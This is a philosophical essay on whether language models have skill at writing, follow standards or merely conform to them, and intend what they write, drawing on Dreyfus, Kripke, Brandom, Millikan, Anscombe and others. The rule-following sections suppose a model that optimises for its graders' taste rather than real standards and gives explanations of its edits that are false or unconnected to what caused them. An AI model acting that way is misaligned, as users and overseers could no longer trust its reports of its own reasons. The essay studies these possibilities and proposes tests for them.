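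Much of this argument doesn't carry over to language models, because Sartre and the grandmaster were describing what absorbed action is like from the inside, and nobody knows whether it is like anything to be a model. The claim about how skill is organised does carry over: experts respond directly to the situation and switch to monitoring when there is trouble. The batsmen are relevant too, since a model's explanation that it cut the caged bird because the image was worn could be a plausible reconstruction that played no part in the edit, as Dreyfus thought experts' explanations often are.

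Writing is also an awkward case for Dreyfus, because a sentence has a meaning that its writer can think about. He counted masterful oratory as absorbed coping, but a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that his strictest version, in which the expert is aware only of attractions and repulsions, can't apply to thinking that has a graspable content. Taylor Carman, a contributor to the reviewed book, offers a more moderate view that fits prose better. He observes that speakers in a good conversation know what they are talking about, but respond to tempo, mood and one another's turns in ways they would struggle to put into words. A writer's sense of rhythm may work like that. If so, Dreyfus could be right about much of how a sentence comes to sound right while McDowell is right about what it means.

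### Experts who think while they perform

In *Thought in Action* (2016), Barbara Montero rejects the common belief that thinking about an action spoils it. She has danced ballet, and she describes deliberating on stage about how to respond to the music and whispering instructions to herself such as "stretch-lift-whoosh". She reports that performances on autopilot have no spark. She also notes that the baseball player Chuck Knoblauch never said his thinking caused his bad throws. In *How Fast Can You Think?* she gives the example of a head nurse who has three minutes to prepare for a pregnant woman with several gunshot wounds. The nurse activates a trauma alert and starts requesting intubation and scans.

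Montero's evidence from dance is personal testimony, like much of Dreyfus's, so it can't refute him on its own. Research on pilots gives her more support. Highly experienced pilots do more analysis than less experienced ones, and the analysis helps them understand problems and respond quickly.

Perhaps experts rely on both thought and automatic processes. Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain (2016), in *Cognition in Skilled Action*, argue that cognitive processes make an important contribution to almost all skilled action. In their theory, Mesh, thought works together with automatic processes, and it adapts the action to its context and solves problems as they come up. Ivy (2023), in *Getting Sophisticated*, surveys recent work in the cognitive science of skill and also favours a hybrid view.

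Ellen Fridland objects to one kind of hybrid view of skill, in which a person's intentions supply all the intelligence and the body carries them out mechanically. She regards skill as control, the ability to adjust what one is doing to suit one's goals, and finds this control in the movements themselves. According to *Skilled bodily capacities* (2019), she argues that the motor system improves by building models of the actions it performs. If Fridland is right about people, a language model's choice of words could itself be skilled, and not just a mechanical way of producing sensible remarks, provided it adjusts to a goal. This leaves open whether a model has goals of its own.

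Dreyfus's defenders have narrowed the dispute. In *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, Rousse and Scapini (2026) say that experts do step back and make a deliberate effort in order to keep learning, so findings about deliberate practice fit Dreyfus's model. The remaining disagreement is about whether thought helps or harms a performance that is already going well.

### Reasoning written before the answer

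Many language models now write out some reasoning before they answer. They produce this reasoning in the same way as everything else they write, and need no rulebook for it either. Dreyfus said that he deliberated only when "coping is blocked", but a model's written reasoning need not mean that it has stopped skilled coping and gone back to working things out like a beginner. Lee Braver, another contributor to the book on the debate, suggests that human thinking is itself a kind of coping, in which a situation draws out thoughts as it draws out movements. On that view, written reasoning is also coping.

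Reasoning written before a draft can still change the result. Suppose a model working on a lover's letter first writes, "This lover is a bad writer, so keep the caged bird", and then keeps it. The note becomes part of the text that shapes the letter, much as Montero's whispered instructions shaped her dancing. Dreyfus's warning about monitoring seems less serious here, because it concerned people who attend to an action while performing it. A model that reasons before drafting is more like a dancer who thinks in rehearsal. And unlike a tennis player in a rally, a novelist can pause for an hour over one sentence without her readers knowing.

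Dreyfus's expert starts to deliberate because something has gone wrong, whereas a model may write out its reasoning because a user or an operator has switched that mode on, even for a thank-you note. The comparison would be closer if the model reasoned briefly about the note and at length about the love letter, or if an internal signal, such as surprise at words someone else inserted, triggered the longer reasoning. Researchers could also ask readers to compare texts written with and without reasoning, without telling them which is which. If Dreyfus's pattern holds for models, reasoning should improve the writing on strange assignments but not on familiar ones, where it might even make the writing worse.

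### Whether a writer needs a body

Tennis requires a body, but a model without one receives a whole draft and can change any word in it. If the lack of a body matters for writing, it must be because of how writers learn or what readers bring to a text.

Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can’t do (but we might do with it)*, identify a way of learning that Dreyfus overlooked. In the 1960s he argued that a computer couldn't in practice play chess by searching every line of play. He also thought programmers couldn't fix this by adding experts' rules of thumb, because experts' knowledge isn't in the form of rules. But Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, stored 700,000 grandmaster games and favoured moves that had worked for strong players in the same position. It used experts' know-how without anyone having to state it. Martin and Williams think language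 models use recorded human writing in much the same way, and they credit the achievement to people and machines together.

The comparison with Deep Blue probably understates what language models can do. Deep Blue looked up positions, and its records couldn't help with a position that nobody had reached. As Dreyfus himself explained, a network doesn't retrieve particular memories and can respond to new cases. If a model can repair a kind of sentence that is not in its training text, it seems odd to deny that it has the skill just because it learned from other people's work, as chess players also do when they study old games.

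*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) compares a model's command of language to the knife work of Cook Ding, a butcher in a classical Chinese story, because no list of rules could capture either one. That may well be true, but it isn't enough to show skill, since no short list of rules captures a memorised telephone directory either.

A model is most likely to lack what people feel in their bodies and seldom write down. "Her heart knocked like a pipe in a cold house" works for readers who have lain awake listening to such a pipe. Plenty of people have written about cold houses, so a model can learn that the image suits fear or loneliness. It might do worse with an image that depends on how a heavy bag changes a person's walk. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that robots controlled by language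 models might learn to cope skilfully with the physical world. If the body matters to prose, a model that learned this way should write better about heavy bags than one trained on text alone.

### Whether a writer needs something to lose

John Haugeland, one of Dreyfus's first doctoral students, wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* explains that caring, in this sense, is a way of being involved in things and more than a feeling of affection. In *Haugeland’s understanding*, Lemelin (2025) applies the idea to the debate about language models and argues that only something that cares in this way and can take responsibility can understand language.

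Dreyfus gave caring a more specific role, strengthening good responses and weakening bad ones while a person learns. Preference training does this for a model, whether or not the model feels anything. Once training ends, though, writing a bad paragraph has no lasting effect on the model, whereas a novelist may wince at a weak page for years and write differently because of it. Again, this limits the model's later learning more than the skill it already has.

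Rousse and Scapini accept that AI lets novices produce work of expert quality, but worry that no person answers for it. A committed accountant treats the standards of her profession as binding and repairs her mistakes, and an engineer who delivers software promises to stand behind it. Rousse and Scapini used language models in drafting and reviewing their article, and state that they take full responsibility for its contents. They consider it an empirical question whether future systems could be convincingly competent in relationships of this kind, but think people shouldn't hand over all such responsibility even if the answer is yes.

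Taking responsibility for a text and writing it well seem to be separate achievements. A hack who despises his publisher can still write excellent thrillers. Haugeland could reply that the hack cares about something, if only his fee, and that a writer who cared about nothing wouldn't notice when a chapter had gone wrong. Researchers could test this claim about behaviour by asking a model to correct only the spelling in a story that also contains a ruinous contradiction, and seeing whether it mentions the contradiction. A model that regularly fails to mention such contradictions, although it can find them when asked, would lack part of what Ryle meant by skill. If it reliably points them out, indifference has not made it a worse editor, though it may still lack something else.

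Other followers of Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher Dreyfus drew on, think better performance wouldn't answer their objection. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) grants that language models seem to have solved a problem Dreyfus raised, since attention can pick out what is relevant without an endless series of rules about context. It objects that machine learning turns everything into something to optimise. This may be a good criticism of how people use the technology, but it doesn't identify anything a skilled writer can do that a model can't. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) does identify a failure: models make false statements, which it attributes to their lack of existential grounding in the world. But every text-only model lacks that grounding, so this lack can't explain why some of them make things up more often than others.

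## Whether a model follows standards of good writing or only conforms to them

People who take responsibility for their writing hold it to some standard. When a novelist cuts "her heart was a caged bird" because worn images weaken a story, the standard is her reason for the cut. A language model might make the same cut without having that reason, just as the earth conforms to the law of gravity without trying to obey it. Conforming to a rule only requires behavior that fits it, while following a rule means acting because the rule requires it. Much of the philosophical debate about this difference concerns arithmetic, where rules seem most definite.

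### Plus and quus

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Suppose a teacher writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and asks a pupil to go on. If the rule is "add 2", the pupil should write 12. But the five numbers also fit the rule "add 2 up to 10, then add 3", and a pupil who understood it that way would write 13. The teacher can explain the rule, but the pupil could understand the explanation in an unexpected way too. Wittgenstein's paradox, as *Machines of Meaning* (2024) quotes it, is that "every course of action can be made to accord with the rule". If so, nothing the pupil writes could count as a mistake.

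The philosopher Saul Kripke developed this into a more explicit argument in 1982, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out. Imagine a woman who has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

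x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has done fits both plus and quus. Both give 4 for 2 and 2, and 110 for 55 and 55. They differ for 68 and 57, where plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. If she meant quus in the past and wants to go on using the word in the same way, she should answer 5.

The sceptic grants that she remembers everything perfectly and can consult every fact about her mind and behaviour. But she never told herself in advance what 68 + 57 is, and Kripke asks, in a passage that Sider quotes in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, "who is to say what function this was?" She may reply that she learned a general method, but the sceptic can also give the words of the method a quus-like reading. Kripke called the sceptic's suggestion crazy, but he thought that some fact about the woman ought to rule it out, and he couldn't find one.

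### Why dispositions don't settle the matter

An obvious candidate is her disposition to answer 125, but people's dispositions are finite. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for numbers too long for anyone to add, and then her dispositions fit both functions again. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although nobody will ever take it there, so a person might also have dispositions that nobody can test. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass would be the same glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person who could add those numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. With that brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't show that she has the ability to be world champion now.

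People are also disposed to make mistakes. Smith always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If he means whatever function his answers fit, then he means one for which 28 is correct, and he has made no mistake. Jared Warren proposes counting only the answers people give in normal conditions, when they are clear-headed. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that a person in those conditions could still give wrong answers for the function she means, unless the description of normal conditions already specifies that function. Kripke's deeper complaint was that a disposition concerns what someone will say, not what she should say given what she means.

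A language model's dispositions are unusually easy to specify, since its weights determine a probability for every possible next token after any text it can take in. But they are finite, because the model can take in only so much text, and they include dispositions to make mistakes. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) treats a model's training data as the finite record in Kripke's argument. Success on the training examples, or on a finite set of new ones, doesn't by itself show that the model has acquired the rule that covers further cases.

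### Two standards that agree in training

The same argument works for prose. Suppose that graders compare a thousand pairs of passages, and that they happen to mark down every worn image and no others. Two standards then fit the training examples equally well: "avoid worn images" and "avoid images these graders mark down". Suppose also that the graders live in a warm country where houses have no heating pipes, and that none of them reads sea stories. The standards will disagree about some new images:

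| Image | Where it appears | "Avoid worn images" | "Avoid images these graders mark down" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her heart was a caged bird | Training | Cut | Cut |
| His smile was a cracked plate | Training | Keep | Keep |
| Her heart knocked like a pipe in a cold house | New story | Keep | Cut |
| The sea was a jealous mistress | New story | Cut | Keep |

A model that cuts the image of the pipe and keeps the jealous mistress has either made two mistakes about worn images or judged both correctly by the graders' taste. This is the same problem as Smith's with 28. A full list of the model's dispositions wouldn't settle which description is right, because both fit everything on the list.

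A model may be following its graders' taste rather than standards of good writing, and the two can differ, for instance when graders favour length. This is a realistic possibility, whereas nobody seriously suspects a friend of meaning quus. One well-known answer to Kripke also helps less here. David Lewis argued that addition is a more natural thing to mean than quaddition because "quadding is worse by a disjunction", meaning that its definition has to switch from one instruction to another. His argument would rule out a standard such as "avoid worn images until 2030, then use them", but it hardly counts against the taste of a group of people, which can be as natural as any other standard of writing.

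Researchers could test the model on images like the pipe and the mistress to see which standard its edits fit. Such tests can rule out rival standards one by one, which may be enough for practical purposes. But they can't show what would make an edit a mistake by the model's own standard, which the main answers to Kripke try to explain.

### Practice and correction

Kripke's answer, on Wittgenstein's behalf, was that a community says Jones means addition by "plus" if his answers agree with theirs often enough and his errors aren't bizarre. Such judgments are useful to them because someone who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts as other people do. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) finds the same idea in sections 199 to 202 of the *Investigations*, where following a rule means taking part in a practice in which people accept some applications of the rule and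 reject others. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) concludes that a machine can match the patterns of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires a practice in which others can evaluate and correct what one does.

Wright (1984) argues that a whole community is no better than a lone speaker at fixing objective meaning. The community's past verdicts are also finite, and they fit quus as well as plus. If agreement made an answer right, a community could never agree on a wrong sum, which is hard to believe.

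The community answer may suit standards of writing better than it suits arithmetic, since it is hard to see what would make an image worn if no reader of English had ever tired of it. But it raises the question of which community sets the standard. During training, graders correct the model, and by their standards it is right to cut the pipe. Once the model is in use, an editor in Glasgow may put the pipe back and explain why.

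Barman and colleagues contrast a speaker, whom other people hold to a rule through a continuing practice, with a model under test, which is held only to a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with recorded judgments. They are right about a model taking a test, but the contrast is weaker for a model working with the editor, who can object to each new sentence as it appears. Her objections can change the model's later edits, though only within that conversation.

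### Brandom's middle way

The philosopher Robert Brandom rejects two simple accounts of rule-following. The first, which he calls regularism, equates following a rule with behaving regularly. On that account nobody can break a rule, because any apparent mistake fits some more complicated regularity. The second, regulism, requires people to consult an explicit rule each time they act. They would then need another rule for applying that one, which leads to a regress much like Ryle's. John McDowell similarly takes Wittgenstein to show that the paradox about following rules depends on the assumption that people must interpret a rule before they can follow it, and that we should give up this assumption.

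Brandom locates norms in how people treat some performances as correct and others as mistakes, and in how they hold speakers to what they have said. A novelist who tells a friend that an image is overused commits herself to objecting to the same image in her own work, offering some evidence if the friend disagrees, and withdrawing the criticism if it turns out that nobody has used the image before.

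Brandom's account allows for mistakes, which regularism doesn't. It is less clear whether the account answers Kripke. Brandom tries to describe what speakers ought to do without assuming what their words mean, but the Stanford Encyclopedia reports the objection that such a description may still fit several meanings.

### The argument that models only conform

In *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, Sambrotta (2026) uses Brandom's account to argue that language models' output only conforms to patterns, though he accepts that it often looks just like that of competent speakers. When people correct a child, they treat her as answerable for what she said, whereas he thinks human feedback in training merely calibrates a system to statistical regularities. Chatbots do offer reasons and retract claims, but he calls these "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions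 without an agent who can undertake the commitments. If he is right, when a model writes "that image is worn", the sentence looks like criticism but commits no one to the claim.

In *Beyond Observable Performance*, Tinto reaches a similar conclusion from Kripke's discussion. If meaning depends on public practices, a speaker must take part in those practices as well as perform well by outward criteria. Tinto therefore proposes that a system has real competence with meaning only if others can sanction it.

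*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) reports Reto Gubelmann's view that training on human feedback brings models into some norm-governed practices. It replies that real participation requires experience, intentionality and accountability, so people merely use models within those practices. The requirement of experience seems out of place in an argument about rules. Brandom's account is based on giving reasons and keeping commitments, and showing that only conscious beings can do that would take a further argument.

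Wilfrid Sellars's early work on language games, which *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI* (Janović and Babič, 2026) discusses, offers a better reply to Sambrotta. Sellars thought that learners couldn't begin by obeying the rules of their language, since they would need another language to represent those rules. He described a middle case, which he called pattern-governed behaviour. Experienced speakers know the rules and reinforce a learner's behaviour until it fits them, although the learner can't yet state or even represent them. The behaviour exists because of the rules, so it doesn't fit them by accident. If children start this way, training by reinforcement doesn't by itself disqualify a model from following rules.

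Sambrotta could reply that children become answerable for what they say as they grow up, and that models don't. But facts about how developers train models can't establish this, because it is a claim about what models can do after training. He also rejects a graded view on which chatbots resemble children who are beginning to talk, because he thinks models respond only to which words tend to occur together. This reasoning looks like the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner identified, since it treats the goal of training as a complete account of what the trained system does.

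Researchers could test for partial answerability. After a model has criticised the image of a caged bird as worn, they could show it a passage it wrote earlier that uses the same image. A model that keeps track of its commitments should criticise its own passage too. It should also pass the intellectualist's test by withdrawing the criticism when it learns that the readers have never come across the image. Passing both tests would be evidence that the model handles commitments as a speaker does. Sambrotta would probably still deny that the model has commitments, but the disagreement would then be about what makes something a speaker.

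Tinto's condition depends on what counts as a sanction. If a sanction has to hurt, the condition requires that a writer have something to lose. If it is enough that others can reject a performance and trust the performer less, people already sanction models. An editor who finds that a model cuts good images will stop asking it for edits. When a person loses an editor's trust this way, that person loses the work. It is less obvious who receives the sanction when a model does, because the conversation in which it cut the pipe is over, the weights are unchanged, and the company may never hear of it.

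### Standards fixed by a history of selection

Millikan's *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990) gives an answer that doesn't depend on a community. A male hoverfly chases a passing female by turning through an angle that depends on how fast her image moves across his eye, though he has never thought about this rule. A sceptic could propose that he really follows a "quoverfly" rule, which is the same except that he should destroy himself if the image moves at one speed that has never come up. This rule fits every successful chase so far. But fitting it doesn't explain why the fly's ancestors caught females, so following it is not one of his biological purposes. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) extend the point to people, since following the quus rule doesn't explain why our predecessors survived.

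Training is also a history of selection, since it strengthens whatever in the model leads to higher scores. Dreyfus observed that a network that seems to have generalised wrongly, by avoiding animals instead of clichés, may just have learned a different category. On Millikan's approach, the network can still count as malfunctioning. If the editor who marked its examples never objected to animals as such, she wasn't rewarding it for avoiding them. Unlike an account based on dispositions, Millikan's theory therefore allows something a model regularly does to be a mistake.

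This account of function is less reassuring about the two standards. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, gives the usual example of a frog that shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt. The frog has misrepresented the dirt as a fly, because its function is to catch flies, which fed frogs in the past as specks did not. In preference training, the graders' approval takes the place of food. If they had approved a worn image by mistake, the model's tendency to write it would have grown just the same. That suggests that the model's function is to please these graders, and that it does its job when it cuts the pipe. A developer could change this by checking the graders' marks against a wider range of readers and discarding the wrong ones, because whether an image was worn would then affect what training rewarded, separately from whether the graders liked it.

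Grindrod applies Millikan's ideas to words more than to models. A word survives because it is useful to speakers and hearers, and a model trained on a record of its uses reproduces it partly for that reason. So when a model writes "worn", the word has its ordinary public meaning. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends the opposite conclusion and denies that deference to other speakers can replace a speaker's own intentions. If Grindrod is right, a model could describe its edits by one standard and make them by another. When it cuts the image of the pipe and explains that the image is worn, its explanation is false in the ordinary sense of "worn", even if the graders would have wanted the cut.

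Grindrod doubts that fine-tuning can give a model the sort of function that mental states would need. Models were already impressive after pretraining, so it would be odd if a relatively marginal procedure gave them meaningful states they had lacked. This objection is weaker when the function is favouring good prose. A pretrained model continues bad writing as readily as good, so such a function would most likely arise in preference training.

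Selection theories make a standard depend on the past, so two models with identical weights but different histories could have different standards. This is a problem for research on models, because studying a model's activations would not be enough to determine which standard it has.

### Which of these could be the model's own rule

A model's "rule" against clichéd imagery may mean an instruction in the prompt, the rule its graders used, or a regularity in the trained model's behavior.

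An instruction is the easiest to test, because a user can change it. If the edits depend on the instruction, they should reverse when "avoid worn images" becomes "use only worn images". Edits made under the original instruction alone are weak evidence, since the model might have cut the caged bird anyway. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) note in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* that a model can have a rule in view without being governed by it.

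Barman and colleagues found a clear example of this gap when they gave models a step-by-step procedure for adding two numbers and asked them to write out every step. On five-digit numbers, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right, but only 24 of those 90 came with a correct sequence of steps. On 35-digit numbers, its accuracy fell to 39% and the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fell from 82% to zero, although the procedure was the same. On geometry problems with a stated criterion, however, Qwen3-32B gave sound derivations for nearly all its correct answers. These models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026. A schoolchild who has to use an unfamiliar method may also find the sum in her own way and muddle the steps. In writing, too, a good edit doesn't show that the stated rule produced it.

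Even when an instruction controls the edits, it doesn't specify how it should be applied. Ryle made the same point about maxims. The model therefore has to apply the instruction using what it learned in training.

The graders' rule helps explain the model's behaviour, but it was the graders who followed it. The model's behaviour is at least pattern-governed in Sellars's sense, which is more than an accidental fit, but acting on the rule takes something further. Paul Horwich, who explains meaning by regularities in the use of words, considered requiring that a rule-follower sometimes correct its first inclination, though he doubted that this was strictly necessary. Janović and Babič object that a model revises its output only when someone prompts it to. This no longer holds for models that write out their reasoning, which often reject a first attempt before they answer. If a model uses the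 same learned standard to judge its drafts and to repair them, there is a good case that it acts on that standard as a rule.

A bare regularity, such as comparing hearts to plumbing in every story, describes a model's output but sets no standard for it. People could still turn the habit into a norm. *Technohybridism* (2026) proposes that a machine-produced regularity becomes a norm once people correct departures from it, expect one another to conform to it, or write it into their guidelines. If magazine editors began asking novelists to compare hearts to plumbing, novelists who complied would be following a rule that the model never followed.

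The two standards also suggest a test of whether a model has learned more than its graders' taste. An editor could tell the model that the people who graded its training examples had never heard a pipe knock. A person who wanted to avoid worn images would conclude that the graders had made a mistake and would restore the image of the pipe. If the model agrees that the image is fresh but keeps cutting similar ones, then it can state the standard while its edits still follow the graders' taste.

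## What it would take for a model to intend what it writes

An intention is a state that settles what an agent will do and guides the agent in doing it. If a novelist cut an image she agreed was fresh, her editor would assume she had an intention and ask what it was. Philosophers disagree about what else an intention requires, so a language model might meet the requirements of one account but not another.

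### Three accounts of intention

Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that people act intentionally when the question "Why?", meant as a request for their reasons, applies to what they are doing. A novelist asked why she is cutting the line "her heart was a caged bird" might answer "Because readers are tired of it". The question still applies if she answers "No particular reason". But if she deleted the line by leaning on the keyboard and answers "I didn't know I was cutting it", the question doesn't apply, and she did not cut the line intentionally.

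Anscombe also thought that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves, and called this practical knowledge. A person can write with her eyes shut and still say what she is writing. If she means to write "pipe" but writes "pine", the mistake is in the writing. Anscombe compared a man's shopping list with the list a detective makes while following him round the shops. If the detective's list doesn't match what the man bought, the list is wrong, but if the man's own list doesn't match, he bought the wrong things.

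On this account, a model that intends its sentence must know what it is writing in some way other than reading it back. This is hard to establish because the draft is part of the model's input, so all its comments on the draft could come from reading it. Researchers have therefore studied whether models disown words that someone else inserted.

In a 1963 paper, Donald Davidson argued that a person acts for a reason when a desire, or some similar attitude, combines with a belief to cause the action. People often have several reasons and act on only one. The novelist may have wanted both to avoid worn images and to shorten the chapter. On Davidson's account, she cut the line for being worn only if her desire to avoid worn images, together with her belief that this image was worn, caused the cut.

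Davidson later pointed out that for an action to be intentional, a desire and belief must cause it in the right way, and he despaired of saying exactly what that way is. Suppose a climber wants to be rid of the man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. His desire and belief caused the man's fall, but he did not drop him intentionally. A model would need internal states that work like a preference for fresh images and a belief that this one is worn, and these states would have to produce the edit. If the model wrote that the image was worn, that could be a reason it had but did not act on.

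Michael Bratman objected that explaining intention by desires and beliefs leaves out commitment. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) he argued that an intention settles a question and constrains later planning. The agent keeps the intention unless something gives her a reason to reconsider, has to work out how to carry it out, and rules out options that conflict with it. Suppose the novelist decides that the cold house will stand for her heroine's fear. She now has to find ways to bring the house into later scenes and rule out plot developments that would make it warm.

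One way to test a model for this kind of commitment is to have it write a long story. If the model is committed to an early choice, that choice should rule out later options, persist after an unrelated question from the user, and change in response to a good argument. Consistency alone is weak evidence, because the opening chapters stay in the model's input and it may only be matching them. The evidence would be stronger if the model chose an ending without writing it down and the early chapters already fit that ending better than others.

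### Whether intending requires believing

Anscombe's account suggests that people who intend to do something believe they will do it. Davidson's counterexample is a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies at once, but doubts that all ten will be legible. If they are, he made them intentionally. In *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, Clark cites an example of Kieran Setiya's that supports a link between intention and belief. A man who has no idea that his humming of Beethoven's Ninth is driving his wife crazy is not driving her crazy intentionally.

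Clark defends a middle position, on which intending to act always comes with a belief that one will, but the belief is not part of the intention, just as a planet must orbit a star that is not part of it. The belief is also not sufficient for the intention. Clark borrows Sarah Paul's example of Anna, who decides to end a love affair and believes that she will, but whose motivation is too weak for her even to try. On Clark's view, Anna lacks the intention because she was never actually going to end the affair.

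A model could be like Anna. It might write "I will avoid stock images" before it starts a story, and predict the same if asked, while the rest of its processing still makes the caged bird likely. The announced plan would then be evidence of a belief at most. A model's activations could also be leading it to write a stock image without anything in the model representing that it will. On Clark's view, the model wouldn't intend to write the image in that case either, just as a walker about to step on an unseen snake doesn't intend to step on it.

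### Intending quality, a word or a message

People who ask whether a model meant what it wrote may be asking whether it intended to write well, to use a particular word, or to communicate something. A diarist who burns her pages may try to write beautifully without wanting to tell anyone anything, while someone who texts "ok" communicates without caring about style.

An intention to write well would have to show across many tasks, as skill does. But it would also have to explain why the model tries to write well, since a skilled writer may not want to on a given day.

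It is harder to say that a model intends particular words, because a random draw usually picks each token. If a model gives "pipe" a probability of 0.4 and "drum" 0.3, it hasn't settled on "pipe" before the draw. It may still intend an image of something knocking, much as a novelist who rolls a die to choose between two good images still intends the image to be good. A model could also settle on a word several tokens ahead, as research on rhyme suggests. People don't choose most of their words in advance either, so the lack of an advance choice doesn't show that a sentence was unintended.

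The philosopher Paul Grice analysed communication as a more complicated intention, in which a speaker wants an audience to respond partly because they recognise that she wants them to. A model that intended to communicate would need more than one that chose "pipe" because it makes a fresher sentence. It would need some representation of a reader and of what the reader will take the model to be doing.

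### Representations and dispositions to act

According to the summary on Iwan Williams's PhilPeople profile, *Intention-like representations in language models?* checks two kinds of internal representation in language models against five properties that philosophers have associated with intentions. Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, finds that the representations resemble intentions in many respects, some perhaps surprising, but differ from human intentions in important ways. This mixed verdict is believable, given how much philosophers disagree about human intentions. It also suggests that whether a model has intentions may be too coarse a question, because a state could guide a sentence as an intention does without persisting as Bratman requires.

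Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether models have the internal representations that beliefs and desires require, and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representations is strong, because models have internal states that carry information about the world and affect what the models do. For example, researchers read the board from the activations of a model trained on Othello games and got only 1.7% of squares wrong. They also trained a version without any games from one of the four possible openings, and it played just as well in games that began with that opening.

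Intending takes more than representing. A model could represent the caged bird as worn and have no tendency to remove it, which is why Goldstein and Levinstein also look for dispositions to act. Some people doubt that producing text is acting, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a person whose whole life took place in text could still have goals. Their best evidence comes from coding agents, which split a goal into steps, write and test code, and try something else when a step fails. This looks much like planning as Bratman describes it.

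Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution about such agents:

- Their goals come from a user's prompt.
- They usually start each session with no memory of the last one.
- Their training may have given them a patchwork of tendencies, with no clear ranking of goals.

The first reason seems weak, because a ghostwriter's goals come from a client and she still intends the sentences she writes. The lack of memory would matter for a novel that took a year, but an intention to finish a paragraph only has to last until the paragraph is done. The patchwork of tendencies is more worrying. If one tendency removes stock images and an unrelated one adds them when the prompt sounds romantic, there may be no fact about which result the model intended.

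They consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. Slight changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, whereas an agent with a goal should reach it by various routes. One possible reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. This accounts for differences between conversations, but not for changes of aim within one. Another reply is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind all the outputs. That goal is too vague to be a useful explanation, because it rules out almost nothing a model might write.

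Whether a model acts on an intention when it writes remains an open question. Researchers could ask a model to revise a passage containing a worn image, such as a caged bird, then reword the request in twenty ways and compare the results. If the model uses a different fresh image each time, only its means vary, not its aim. If half the versions bring back the caged bird, it is hard to say that the model was trying to avoid worn images.

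### Names that nobody has used before

Another argument that models have intentions is based on how names get their meaning. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald examine the view that a language model is a cultural technology like a printing press, which passes on what people have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. They first defend this view against the objection that models write new sentences. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the page blew into the machine by accident. A new sentence can inherit its meaning in a similar way if its words come from human text and the model combines them in a way that depends on that text being intelligible. So "her heart knocked like a pipe in a cold house" could be meaningful even if nobody had written it before and the model intended nothing by it.

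New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for them and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a pamphlet, served on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. It can't have inherited this reference from the training text if nobody had used it for him before. On a standard theory that Lederman and Mahowald take from Kripke, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for a particular thing, so if GPT-4 introduced this one, it had such an intention.

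Perhaps the intention belonged to a person instead. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The graders who gave feedback in training. But models without that training could probably do the task well enough too.
- The people who built the model. But two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if the name referred only in the chatbot's output.
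- The person who wrote the prompt. But a program that generates random prompts could produce this one by chance, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- The reader. But if readers can give text its meaning, then marks that the wind happens to make in sand could have a meaning too.

They think the appeal to readers is the most promising of these, although it needs more work. The case against appealing to the prompt's author seems weaker than they suggest, because it relies on a judgment about a very strange situation. Someone who thinks the user's request gives the name its reference can deny that the name would refer without a user.

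Lederman and Mahowald's argument is strongest for people who already accept interpretationism. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well, which means accurately, across many circumstances, and in a way that makes predictions easy to work out. Saying that a friend wants coffee meets this standard, and is much more practical than predicting her movements from atomic physics. An apple doesn't count as wanting to reach the ground, because nobody can specify independently when it wants this. An interpretationist may well think that a language model is more like the friend. The view doesn't require consciousness or any particular kind of inner state, and Lederman and Mahowald make no claims about whether models are conscious.

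Someone who thinks intentions must be particular inner states will want more evidence than this. One could also deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this response. They conclude only that new names provide some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, as interpretationists understand these.

Even if the argument works, it supports only the claim that GPT-4 intended to refer to Robespierre, not that it was trying to write well about him. To test the second claim, an interpretationist would ask whether "it wanted to avoid worn images" predicts what a model does with new images, and with the love letter by the character who writes badly. Ryle's tests for skill could therefore also provide evidence of intention, if the results are easier to predict from a desire than from a list of habits.

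### A definition that researchers can test

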